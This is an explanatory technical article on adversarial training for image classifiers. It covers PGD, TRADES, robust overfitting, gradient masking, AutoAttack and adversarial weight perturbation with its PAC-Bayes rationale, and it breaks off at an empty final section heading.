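# Adversarial training with perturbed weights and perturbed features: how it works, what it does to the decision boundary, and whether the gains are real

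## What are adversarial training, margin and smoothness?

Adversarial training is a machine learning technique for making classifiers harder to fool. A classifier, now usually a neural network, assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. In 2013 researchers showed that a very small, carefully chosen change to a photograph, one that a person would hardly notice, can make an accurate network give the wrong class. Adversarial training produces such altered pictures during training and fits the network to them with their correct labels. Some later methods also perturb the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and others use its internal features (the intermediate values it computes from an input). Explanations of why these methods work use the terms "margin" and "smoothness", each of which has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

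### Adversarial examples and the budget

An input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if the network misclassifies x′ and the distance between x and x′ is at most some small number ε, the perturbation budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this definition and assumes that a change this small leaves the true class the same, so the network's answer should not change either. For pictures, the usual distance is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single colour value. Real attackers can make other changes, such as rotating the picture, but Carlini and colleagues argue that a network that fails within this narrow budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

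Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes (aeroplanes, frogs, trucks and so on), of which 10,000 serve as test data. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the standard budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each value by up to eight levels in either direction. Some papers write 0.031, which is nearly the same. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and it depends a good deal on which attack is used.

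### The min-max objective and the PGD step

The modern form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each training input with the worst loss anywhere inside the budget:

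min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. One step is

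x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each colour value. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then brings any value that has left the budget back inside it. For example, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a colour value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient points upwards every time. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. In practice, the attack starts at a random point inside the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered picture.

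Training alternates between the two halves of the objective. For each batch of pictures, it runs PGD to alter them, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered pictures, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this lowers the worst-case loss when the loss function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

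Their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. After adversarial training with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy under PGD-20 (PGD with 20 steps) was 45.8%. That was a strong result in 2017, and adversarial training has continued to produce real gains in robustness along with real losses in clean accuracy.

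### Input margin and logit margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The input margin of a picture is its distance from the nearest point of that boundary. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses "margin" in this sense. The logit margin is measured at the network's output, as the score (logit) of the true class minus the highest score of any other class.

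A linear classifier with two inputs shows that the logit margin can grow while the input margin stays the same. Let the score difference between the true class and the other class be w · x, with w = (3, 1) and x = (1, 1). The logit margin is 3 + 1 = 4. The smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary lowers both coordinates by the same amount t, which lowers the score by 3t + t = 4t. The score reaches zero at t = 4/(3 + 1) = 1, at the point (0, 0), so the input margin is 1. Multiplying w by 10 raises the logit margin to 40, which makes the classifier look more confident. But the boundary doesn't move, so an attacker still needs to change each coordinate by only 40/(30 + 10) = 1 to reach it.

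A deep network has no such formula for its input margin because its boundary is curved, but here too a larger logit margin is evidence of a larger input margin only if the slope of the scores has not grown along with it. A correctly classified picture is robust within a perturbation budget ε when its input margin exceeds ε. True robust accuracy is the share of such pictures, so it does not measure how far beyond ε the boundary lies. Ding and colleagues showed that training with a fixed ε maximizes either a lower or an upper bound on the input margins. They proposed choosing a separate ε for each training input instead.

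### TRADES and the price of moving the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the boundary into the bookkeeping of errors. They split robust error into two parts: the error on unaltered inputs, and the "boundary error", which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. In the notation that later papers use, it is

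min over θ of E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities for x′ differ from those for x. The first term trains the network to classify clean inputs correctly. The KL term penalizes any change in the network's output within the budget, regardless of the label, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The number β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the weight of the KL term relative to the first term.

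Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which clean accuracy and robustness conflict. Points lie on a line, and the correct label flips every ε along it. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly makes no clean errors, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error with or without an attack. Real images are far less extreme, but they also show the trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a small network, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy.

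### Two loss landscapes

"Smoothness" usually refers to a loss landscape, which is how the loss changes as the input or the weights change. In the input loss landscape, the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. Adversarial training flattens this landscape directly, because it reduces the highest loss within ε of each training image.

The weight loss landscape shows how the loss changes when the weights move and the data stay fixed. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) plots it as g(a) = ρ(w + a·d), where ρ is the adversarial loss averaged over the training pictures, w is the network's weights, d is a random direction in weight space and a is the distance moved. The plot needs fresh adversarial examples at every point, because examples made for the original weights are weaker against the shifted ones and make the landscape look flatter than it is. The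 direction d also needs to be scaled to the size of the weights in each filter of the network. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, so an absolute distance in weight space means very little.

Unlike a flat input landscape around a picture, a flat weight landscape gives no direct information about nearby inputs, so any link from it to robustness needs separate evidence. Input smoothness also differs from input margin. In the linear example, dividing w by 10 makes the score slope ten times gentler without moving the boundary.

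### Robust overfitting

Ordinary neural networks usually tolerate long training well, but adversarially trained ones do not. In one run from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a PreAct ResNet-18 (a fairly small 18-layer image network) trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. By the end, its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 84% on training pictures and 43% on test pictures, a robust generalization gap of 41 points. Ordinary training on clean pictures leaves a gap of under 10. The network had performed best on test data at epoch 103, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates).

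Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, one of their larger networks peaked at 56.8% robust accuracy and finished at 48.6%. Wider networks did better overall but showed the same decline. The remedy that worked was early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest. Choosing that point with the test data would bias the result, so they set aside 1,000 training images to choose it. A PreAct ResNet-18 stopped this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test data.

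TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, which researchers took to be a substantial advance over plain PGD training. Under a PGD attack with the same number of steps, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training with early stopping. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They also tried weight penalties and two ways of modifying the training images, but none of these alone beat early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping clearly did, at 59.8%. A method therefore has to beat an early-stopped baseline to count as an improvement in robustness, since comparing it with the last epoch of plain training can overstate its gain by several percentage points.

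### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on that picture, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Checking every altered picture is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and even whole-number changes of up to eight levels allow as many as 17 to the power 3,072 altered pictures. A longer search can lower the bound, as it did for the network of Mądry and colleagues, where the same network had a measured robust accuracy of 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

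The error can be far larger when a network's gradients mislead the attack, a condition known as gradient masking. This can happen even in the linear example, where a score difference of 40 puts the probability of the true class within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. In the usual 32-bit precision, a computer rounds that probability to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to move in, even though adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.7% under a cross-entropy PGD attack but 41.2% under an attack with a different loss. Just dividing the network's scores by a constant made the cross-entropy kind of attack far more effective.

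Masking has been common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on it. These seven used operations with no usable derivative, added randomness, or chained so many computations that the gradient exploded or vanished. Attacks tailored to them broke six completely and one in part, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues held up. The researchers also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step attack, an attack without access to the gradients doing better than one with it, or an attack failing on some inputs even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. These signs help to catch masking, but their absence does not rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist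 Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list does not cover every case, although researchers had made a habit of treating a clean result as proof that a defence did not rely on masking.

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn, and its loss divides a difference between scores by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying all scores by ten has no effect. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and keeps those that help. A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. This rule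 slightly lowers measured robustness even for a network whose robustness is real. On a model from Mądry's group, 44.28% of the test pictures survived the strongest single attack, and 44.04% survived all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than ten points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test for new defences, and an attack designed for a particular defence can still lower the accuracy further. In easier settings, a proof can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one handwritten-digit classifier, AutoAttack gave 93.96% and a certificate guaranteed 93.32%, so the true value lies between them. In 2020, no certificate gave nearly as tight a bound on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

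RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now scores defences with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the leaderboard's 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which date from 2018 to 2024. The most robust entry has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a similar architecture. More than half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because no figure exists for the same one, but the average gap is much the same, at 7.9 points, among the exact matches alone.

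## How does adversarial weight perturbation work?

Wu, Xia and Wang developed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) from a study of robust overfitting and introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They plotted a network's weight loss landscape every 20 epochs during adversarial training. The landscape stayed flat and the robust generalization gap stayed small until robust accuracy on test data peaked. After that, the landscape sharpened as the gap widened.

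That could have been a side effect of the drop in learning rate shortly before the peak, so Wu and colleagues also tried two schedules that change the rate gradually. The gap began to widen after about epoch 120 with one schedule and near epoch 175 with the other. In both runs, the landscape sharpened at about the same time. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, overfitting and sharpening both began around epoch 10. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found the same pattern with their own flatness measures in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. But these are correlations, and a network that starts to memorize its training pictures might well show both a wide gap and a sharp landscape without either causing the other.

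A flat landscape doesn't guarantee a good network either. Among the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest robust accuracy on test data. The early-stopped network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training pictures, so even with a small gap its test accuracy was modest. AWP is meant to keep the landscape flat through the full training run.

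### Why the plots need fresh adversarial examples

Two earlier groups had looked for a link between the weight landscape and robust generalization but found none. They generated adversarial images once, against the original network, and reused them for every perturbed set of weights. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to this reuse.

If the reused pictures are the worst ones for the original weights, the curve they produce touches the true curve at zero shift. Everywhere else it lies on or below the true curve, because the true curve takes the highest loss within the budget. Running PGD again for each shifted network removes most of the error but takes longer. One plot took about two hours on a single graphics card, and a version with two directions took about four days. Ten random directions gave curves of much the same shape, so the one-direction plot seems adequate.

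### Two maximizations and a relative limit

Plain adversarial training minimizes the adversarial loss ρ(w). Wu and colleagues add a term for sharpness, ρ(w + v) − ρ(w), which is how much the loss rises when a shift v moves the weights. The two copies of ρ(w) cancel, which leaves ρ(w + v). AWP then picks the worst v in an allowed region V:

min over w of max over v in V of (1/n) Σ max over ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′ᵢ; w + v), yᵢ)

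Here n is the number of training pictures and ℓ is the loss on one of them. As an invented example, suppose one network has an adversarial loss of 0.50, which its worst weight shift raises to 0.80, and another has a loss of 0.55, which its worst shift raises to 0.60. The first network is better under plain adversarial training, which compares 0.50 with 0.55, but the second is better under AWP, which compares 0.80 with 0.60.

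Training minimizes the worst-case loss, which is the largest value of ρ(w + v) over the allowed perturbations v. Since v = 0 is allowed, this loss is never below ρ(w), so a network with a high ρ(w) also has a high worst-case loss. A reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* objected that training could shrink the difference ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) simply by raising ρ(w), which would be a problem if the difference were the whole objective.

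Each picture gets its own worst change x′, but all the pictures in a batch share one weight shift v. If v raises the loss on one picture and lowers it equally on another, the two effects cancel, so v has to raise the loss on the batch as a whole. This is why Wu and colleagues describe the input attack as a local worst case and the weight attack as a global one, and why the order of the two maximizations matters.

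AWP limits the shift separately in each layer l:

‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖

The norm ‖·‖ is the length of the weight vector, and γ is a small fraction such as 0.005. Typical weight sizes differ from layer to layer, so a single absolute limit would be too tight for some layers and too loose for others. An absolute limit would also give different results for networks that compute the same function. For example, a network might have two layers of one weight each, a = 2 and b = 1, and give a positive input x the score a·b·x. A second network with a = 20 and b = 0.1 gives the same score for every such input, and at x = 1 both score 2. Lowering every weight by 0.05 reduces the first network's score to 1.95 × 0.95 ≈ 1.85 and the second's to 19.95 × 0.05 ≈ 1.00. Lowering every weight by 10% reduces both scores to 1.62.

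The relative limit solves this problem only when whole layers are rescaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a single hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves every output unchanged, but a limit on the layer's total length does not adjust for that.

### One training step

With the default settings, AWP processes a batch of pictures in four stages:

1. It runs ten steps of PGD on the pictures, using the current weights w.
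2. It computes the gradient g of the batch's average adversarial loss with respect to the weights, and shifts each layer uphill by v_l = γ‖w_l‖ · g_l/‖g_l‖. This single step goes exactly to the edge of the allowed region.
3. It computes the gradient again, on the same altered pictures, at the shifted weights w + v.
4. It takes an ordinary downhill step with this second gradient and removes the shift.

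The update is therefore w ← w − η · ∇ρ(w + v), where η is the learning rate. This moves the original weights w in the direction that reduces the loss at w + v, a nearby point where the loss is higher.

Here is one such step for the two-weight network, again with invented numbers. γ = 0.1 is far larger than in real use, to make its effect visible. Let the input be 1.1, the budget 0.1, the learning rate 0.1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), which falls as the score rises. The attack moves the input to 1.0, which raises the loss from 0.105 to 0.127. The weight shift then lowers a from 2 to 1.8 and b from 1 to 0.9, which reduces the score to 1.62 and raises the loss to 0.181. The gradient at these shifted weights is −0.149 for a and −0.297 for b. A gradient descent step moves the weights to 1.815 and 0.930, and removing the shift adds back 0.2 and 0.1, giving 2.015 and 1.030. Plain adversarial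 training would have given 2.012 and 1.024.

In this example the shift only makes the update larger. In a real network it usually turns the update as well, because the slope changes faster in some directions than in others. For small γ, the worst-case loss is approximately

ρ(w) + γ · Σ ‖w_l‖ · ‖g_l‖

with the sum running over the layers. AWP thus roughly adds a penalty on steep slopes, which it measures relative to the size of each layer. In the example this formula gives 0.127 + 0.1 × (2 × 0.119 + 1 × 0.238) ≈ 0.175, not far from the actual 0.181.

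Stage 3 reuses the adversarial images that PGD made for the unshifted weights, the same shortcut that spoiled the earlier landscape plots. AWP can avoid this by attacking the shifted network and then shifting the weights again. In practice this hardly helps, probably because the shifts are small.

The procedure does not depend on a particular loss. To combine AWP with TRADES, one generates the perturbed images using the KL term and computes both weight gradients from the full TRADES loss. The same alternation between inputs and weights still appears in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which is about fine-tuning models that connect images with text.

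### How many steps, and how large a shift

Wu and colleagues tested these choices with a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Taking five or ten steps on the weights instead of one left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Alternating between perturbing the images and the weights for two or three rounds brought only slight improvements and took much longer.

A better search for the worst shift does not produce a better network. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) reports the same result for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a close relative of AWP that in its basic form leaves the inputs unaltered. SAM's one-step search often fell well short of the true maximum. Taking ten steps lowered the best radius for the shift on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.05 but did not noticeably improve accuracy. A more thorough search makes a given radius act like a larger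 one, so tuning the radius has much the same effect and takes less compute.

Wu and colleagues report that the default version adds about 8% to training time. Two of the paper's reviewers doubted this, and one expected training time to double. A count of the gradient computations supports the lower figure. Plain training with ten-step PGD needs eleven backward passes for each batch, ten for the images and one for the weights, and AWP adds a twelfth, an increase of about 9%. The overhead would be larger with a one-step attack, where the count would go from two to three, an increase of 50%.

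The size of the shift matters much more than the number of steps. Both plain adversarial training and TRADES gained clearly from AWP when γ was between 0.001 and 0.005. At γ = 0.02, the landscape was flattest and the generalization gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images, so maximizing flatness is the wrong target. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same rise and fall and attributes it to capacity, because a network that has to withstand large weight shifts has less left to withstand attacks on its inputs.

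### Random noise in place of the worst shift

Adding random noise to the weights is an older, simpler way to look for flat regions and needs no extra gradient. Wu and colleagues compared it with AWP over noise sizes from γ = 0.0001 to γ = 2. They first applied both to an adversarially trained network. The adversarial perturbation raised the loss sharply at γ = 0.005, while random noise had an obvious effect only at γ = 1, where its norm equals that of the weights.

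The difference is this large because a layer has so many weights. In a layer with a million weights, a random direction typically has only about a thousandth of its length along the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Nearly all of a random shift therefore does nothing to raise the loss, while AWP shifts the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

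The same imbalance appeared in training. Random noise did not flatten the landscape until γ reached 0.6, and it matched the flatness of AWP only at γ = 1, a shift 200 times larger than AWP used. Robust accuracy on test data barely changed for noise up to γ = 0.3, then fell from γ = 0.6 onwards because the network could no longer fit its training images. No amount of random noise produced both a flat landscape and a good fit. With AWP, robust accuracy improved clearly for γ between 0.001 and 0.01.

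Worst-case weight shifts are not always better than random ones. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose weights are randomly corrupted, as might happen on future low-power hardware. For these networks, SAM's adversarial shifts beat random ones when the corruption was small but did poorly when it was large. AWP uses small shifts, and its networks run with their weights intact.

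### Robust accuracy under PGD

The main comparison used a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a budget of 8/255 and a PGD-20 attack on the test pictures. It included four common remedies for overfitting: L1 and L2 penalties, which discourage large weights; cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each training picture; and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

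| Training method | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| with L1 penalty | 51.95 | 48.76 | 82.77 |
| with L2 penalty | 51.60 | 47.37 | 81.05 |
| with cutout | 52.78 | 50.37 | 80.99 |
| with mixup | 52.87 | 49.76 | 78.76 |
| with AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |

At the last epoch, AWP leads plain adversarial training by 10.3 points, but most of that lead comes from avoiding robust overfitting. The gain is 2.6 points when each method's best checkpoint is compared. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* likewise attributes AWP's benefit mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. But 2.6 points is much larger than the variation between runs (the standard deviations are below 0.4), and none of the other four remedies gained more than 0.1 points at the best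 checkpoint. With AWP, the network lost only 0.7 points between its best checkpoint and its last, so the choice of when to stop training matters much less.

The paper gives γ = 0.01 for these runs in one section and γ = 0.005 in another, although both sections report the same averages and standard deviations, so it is unclear which value was used. Both values lie in the range where AWP helped, but anyone repeating the experiment should try both.

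AWP also lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points at the best checkpoint, but it raised clean accuracy from 89.57% to 90.18% in an easier setting, where the budget limited the straight-line (L2) distance between pictures to 128/255. The best robust accuracy in that setting rose from 69.15% to 72.69%. Under the usual L-infinity budget, AWP raised robust accuracy from 27.22% to 30.71% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 53.36% to 59.12% on SVHN.

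AWP also improved robustness in larger networks. Wu and colleagues added it, with γ = 0.005, to five training methods on wide networks, and PGD-20 accuracy rose by 1.1 to 4.0 points. TRADES went from 56.33% to 59.27%, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The smallest gain, from 62.60% to 63.73%, came with a method that already used extra unlabelled images. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose for all five methods.

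### The PAC-Bayes argument

All four reviewers complained that the submitted paper had no theory to explain these gains. The published version adds an argument based on a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds apply to a classifier with random noise added to its weights. They limit its average error on new data in terms of its average error on the training data and its distance from a "prior", a distribution over weights that must be independent of the training data.

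Wu and colleagues adapted a bound from Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*. Let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. For this argument only, let ρ be the share of training pictures that the network gets wrong under the worst attack, and R the same share for new pictures. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training pictures,

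E[R(w + u)] ≤ ρ(w) + { E[ρ(w + u)] − ρ(w) } + 4 · √( (1/n) · ( ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2n/δ) ) )

The term in braces is the average sharpness. Wu and colleagues set σ = α‖w‖ for some constant α, so the fraction ‖w‖²/(2σ²) becomes 1/(2α²). (The paper has 1/(2α), apparently a slip.) The last term is then the same for every network, so only the training error and the sharpness are left to reduce. Because an average cannot exceed a maximum, the average sharpness is at most the worst-case sharpness, which AWP lowers.

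This argument has gaps, some of them easy to repair. The bound covers the noisy network, but people use the one without noise. The SAM paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), closes this gap by explicitly assuming that noise does not lower the error on new data, which is plausible at the end of training. Tying σ to the length of the learned weights also makes the prior depend on the training data, which the theorem forbids. The proof in the SAM paper avoids this by fixing a list of possible variances in advance.

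The step from the average to the maximum is harder to justify. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the maximum over all possible u includes every possible network, however bad, and the bound becomes useless. AWP searches only a small ball, and for the bound to apply to that ball, the noise must almost always land inside it. In a network with ten million weights, roughly the size of a PreAct ResNet-18, treated as a single layer, the length of the noise is close to σ · √10,000,000, or about 3,160σ. To keep this at 0.005‖w‖, α must be about 0.0000016. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the last term of the bound is then about 8,000, although the error rate being bounded can never exceed 1. Bringing that term below 1 requires an α of nearly 0.013, which makes the noise about 40 times as long as the weights.

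Another difficulty is that the bound counts errors, while AWP trains with cross-entropy because an error count has no useful gradient. A misclassified picture has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because its true class has a probability of at most one half. A low cross-entropy at the shifted weights therefore implies few errors there. But a small rise in cross-entropy can bring many new errors if many pictures are only just on the correct side of the decision boundary, so flatness in cross-entropy does not establish flatness in the error count.

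A bound can be far too loose and still rank networks in the right order. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this for ordinary training, without attacks. Worst-case sharpness alone could mislead, because some small networks had a flatter landscape after training on random labels than on correct ones. Combining sharpness with the size of the weights separated the two cases, but did not explain why the error did not grow in very wide networks. A later study of more than 10,000 networks, summarized in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), found rank correlations with generalization of only 0.360 and 0.398 for two such combined measures. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) follows this combination more closely than AWP does, training robust networks on an objective with both a weight penalty and a flatness term.

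Andriushchenko and Flammarion raise an objection that applies to the PAC-Bayes justification for AWP. The theorem is about random noise, and replacing the average with a maximum only loosens the bound. If the bound explained the results, random noise should work at least as well as the worst shift. In their experiments with unaltered images, random noise gave only a marginal improvement, as did the worst shift for the training set as a whole. Only a separate worst shift for each small batch helped substantially, and the bound is loosest for that version. AWP also computes its shift batch by batch, and random noise barely helped in adversarial training either. The PAC-Bayes argument gives a reason to care about flat regions in general, but it does not explain why AWP helps more than random noise.

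## Does flatness in the weights make a classifier more robust?

Flatness in the weights is linked to robustness to input changes because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights. For a single linear score, a change to the weights can have the same effect as a change to the input, and vice versa, but the link weakens as the model becomes more like a real network. Across many trained networks, flatter ones tend to be more robust, but there are clear exceptions, and a network can be made much flatter without moving its decision boundary.

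### A weight shift that acts like an input shift

Take a classifier with a single score w · x, which is positive when the answer is right. Suppose an opponent may add to the weights any vector v of length at most γ‖w‖. The score changes by v · x, and the worst v points directly away from x, which lowers the score by γ‖w‖·‖x‖. A second opponent may instead add to the input any vector δ with a straight-line (L2) length of at most ε. The worst δ points away from w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖. The two opponents do equal damage when

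ε = γ‖x‖

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, typically about 0.5, so its length is about √3,072 × 0.5 ≈ 28. For γ = 0.005, a typical setting for AWP, the matching input change has a length of 0.005 × 28 = 0.14. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a change of length √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. If all the weights are equally large, an attacker can use that entire length to lower the score. A weight shift would then need γ ≈ 0.062 to lower the score as much, about twelve times the value AWP typically uses and three times the value at which AWP began to harm robust accuracy.

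For one picture and a linear score, the smallest relative weight shift that changes the answer is w · x/(‖w‖·‖x‖). Multiplying this by ‖x‖ gives exactly the L2 input margin, w · x/‖w‖.

### One shift for many pictures

The match is looser for AWP itself, because a whole batch shares one weight shift. Let w = (1, 0), and take two pictures of the same class, (1, 3) and (1, −3), both with a score of 1. A weight shift of length at most γ, chosen for one picture alone, can lower its score by up to γ√10 ≈ 3.16γ. A shared shift (v₁, v₂) changes the two scores by v₁ + 3v₂ and v₁ − 3v₂. The v₂ terms cancel in the average, so the average score falls by at most γ, less than a third as much.

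With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the worst shared shift lowers the average margin by γ‖w‖ times the length of the average of yᵢxᵢ. Separate shifts lower it by γ‖w‖ times the average length of the xᵢ. If a batch holds 128 equally long pictures whose vectors yᵢxᵢ are at right angles, the shared shift is √128 ≈ 11 times weaker, and the matching input change drops from 0.14 to about 0.012. This shows why flatness for a batch can leave individual pictures exposed, although the factor of 11 is only an illustration, because real pictures are not at right angles and the cross-entropy loss gives more weight to pictures with low scores.

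### Through the first layer of a deep network

A deep network can be written as f(x) = g(W₁x), where W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights and g is everything after it. The output f can be a class score or the loss. Let q be the gradient of g with respect to W₁x. The chain rule gives

∇ₓf = W₁ᵀq and ∇_W₁ f = q xᵀ

The second gradient is a matrix, and each of its entries is one entry of q times one entry of x. Its overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖·‖_F) is therefore ‖q‖·‖x‖. The first gradient has a length of at most ‖W₁‖·‖q‖. Eliminating ‖q‖ leaves

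‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖∇_W₁ f‖_F / ‖x‖

The product of the two norms on the right also appears in the first-layer term of AWP's approximate penalty, γ·‖w_l‖·‖g_l‖. So for a batch of one image, lowering this penalty also lowers an upper bound on the slope of the loss in input space.

This guarantees a small input gradient at one point but not safety across the whole budget, because the loss can be level at x and climb steeply a short distance away. The linear classifier with a score difference of 40 is an extreme case, since its loss is almost level but its boundary is no further away. Guaranteeing safety across the budget would require a small gradient at every point between x and the altered picture, but AWP computes its weight gradient only at the altered picture.

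A stronger result holds if flatness means the true worst case and not just the slope. A change to the first layer can copy any input change δ, because

W₁(x + δ) = (W₁ + V)x, with V = W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖²

and the length of V is at most ‖δ‖/‖x‖ times that of W₁. So if no first-layer shift of relative size γ raises the loss on this picture above some level, no input change of length up to γ‖x‖ does either. This is the linear result again, now for a deep network and for every change within the radius. But it requires the worst shift for each picture separately, while AWP takes a single gradient step for the whole batch.

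Both results also assume that every entry of W₁ can vary independently, but image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. For example, a network whose filter has one weight k might compute k·x₁ − k·x₂ on a picture with two pixels. On a uniform picture the output is 0 for any k, so it is perfectly flat in the weight. Raising one pixel by t and lowering the other by t still changes the output by 2kt, an effect that no change to k can reproduce on the uniform picture.

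*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) bounds the effect of input and weight changes together. In simplified form, let m be the predicted class's lead over the next class, a the most that an input change within the budget can reduce that lead, and s the most that a unit of weight movement can change any class score. The prediction then stays the same under any such input change combined with any weight shift smaller than (m − a)/(2s), provided that both changes are small enough for a and s to apply. The factor of 2 is needed because a weight shift can lower the leading score while raising another. With m = 4, a = 1 and s = 10, the safe radius is 0.15. The paper takes the smallest such radius over the training set. A network that keeps its lead after the worst input change will therefore also tolerate some movement of its weights. The converse doesn't follow.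 A small s makes the weights flat, but the theorem gives no protection against an attack on the input if a is larger than m.

### How closely flatness tracks robustness

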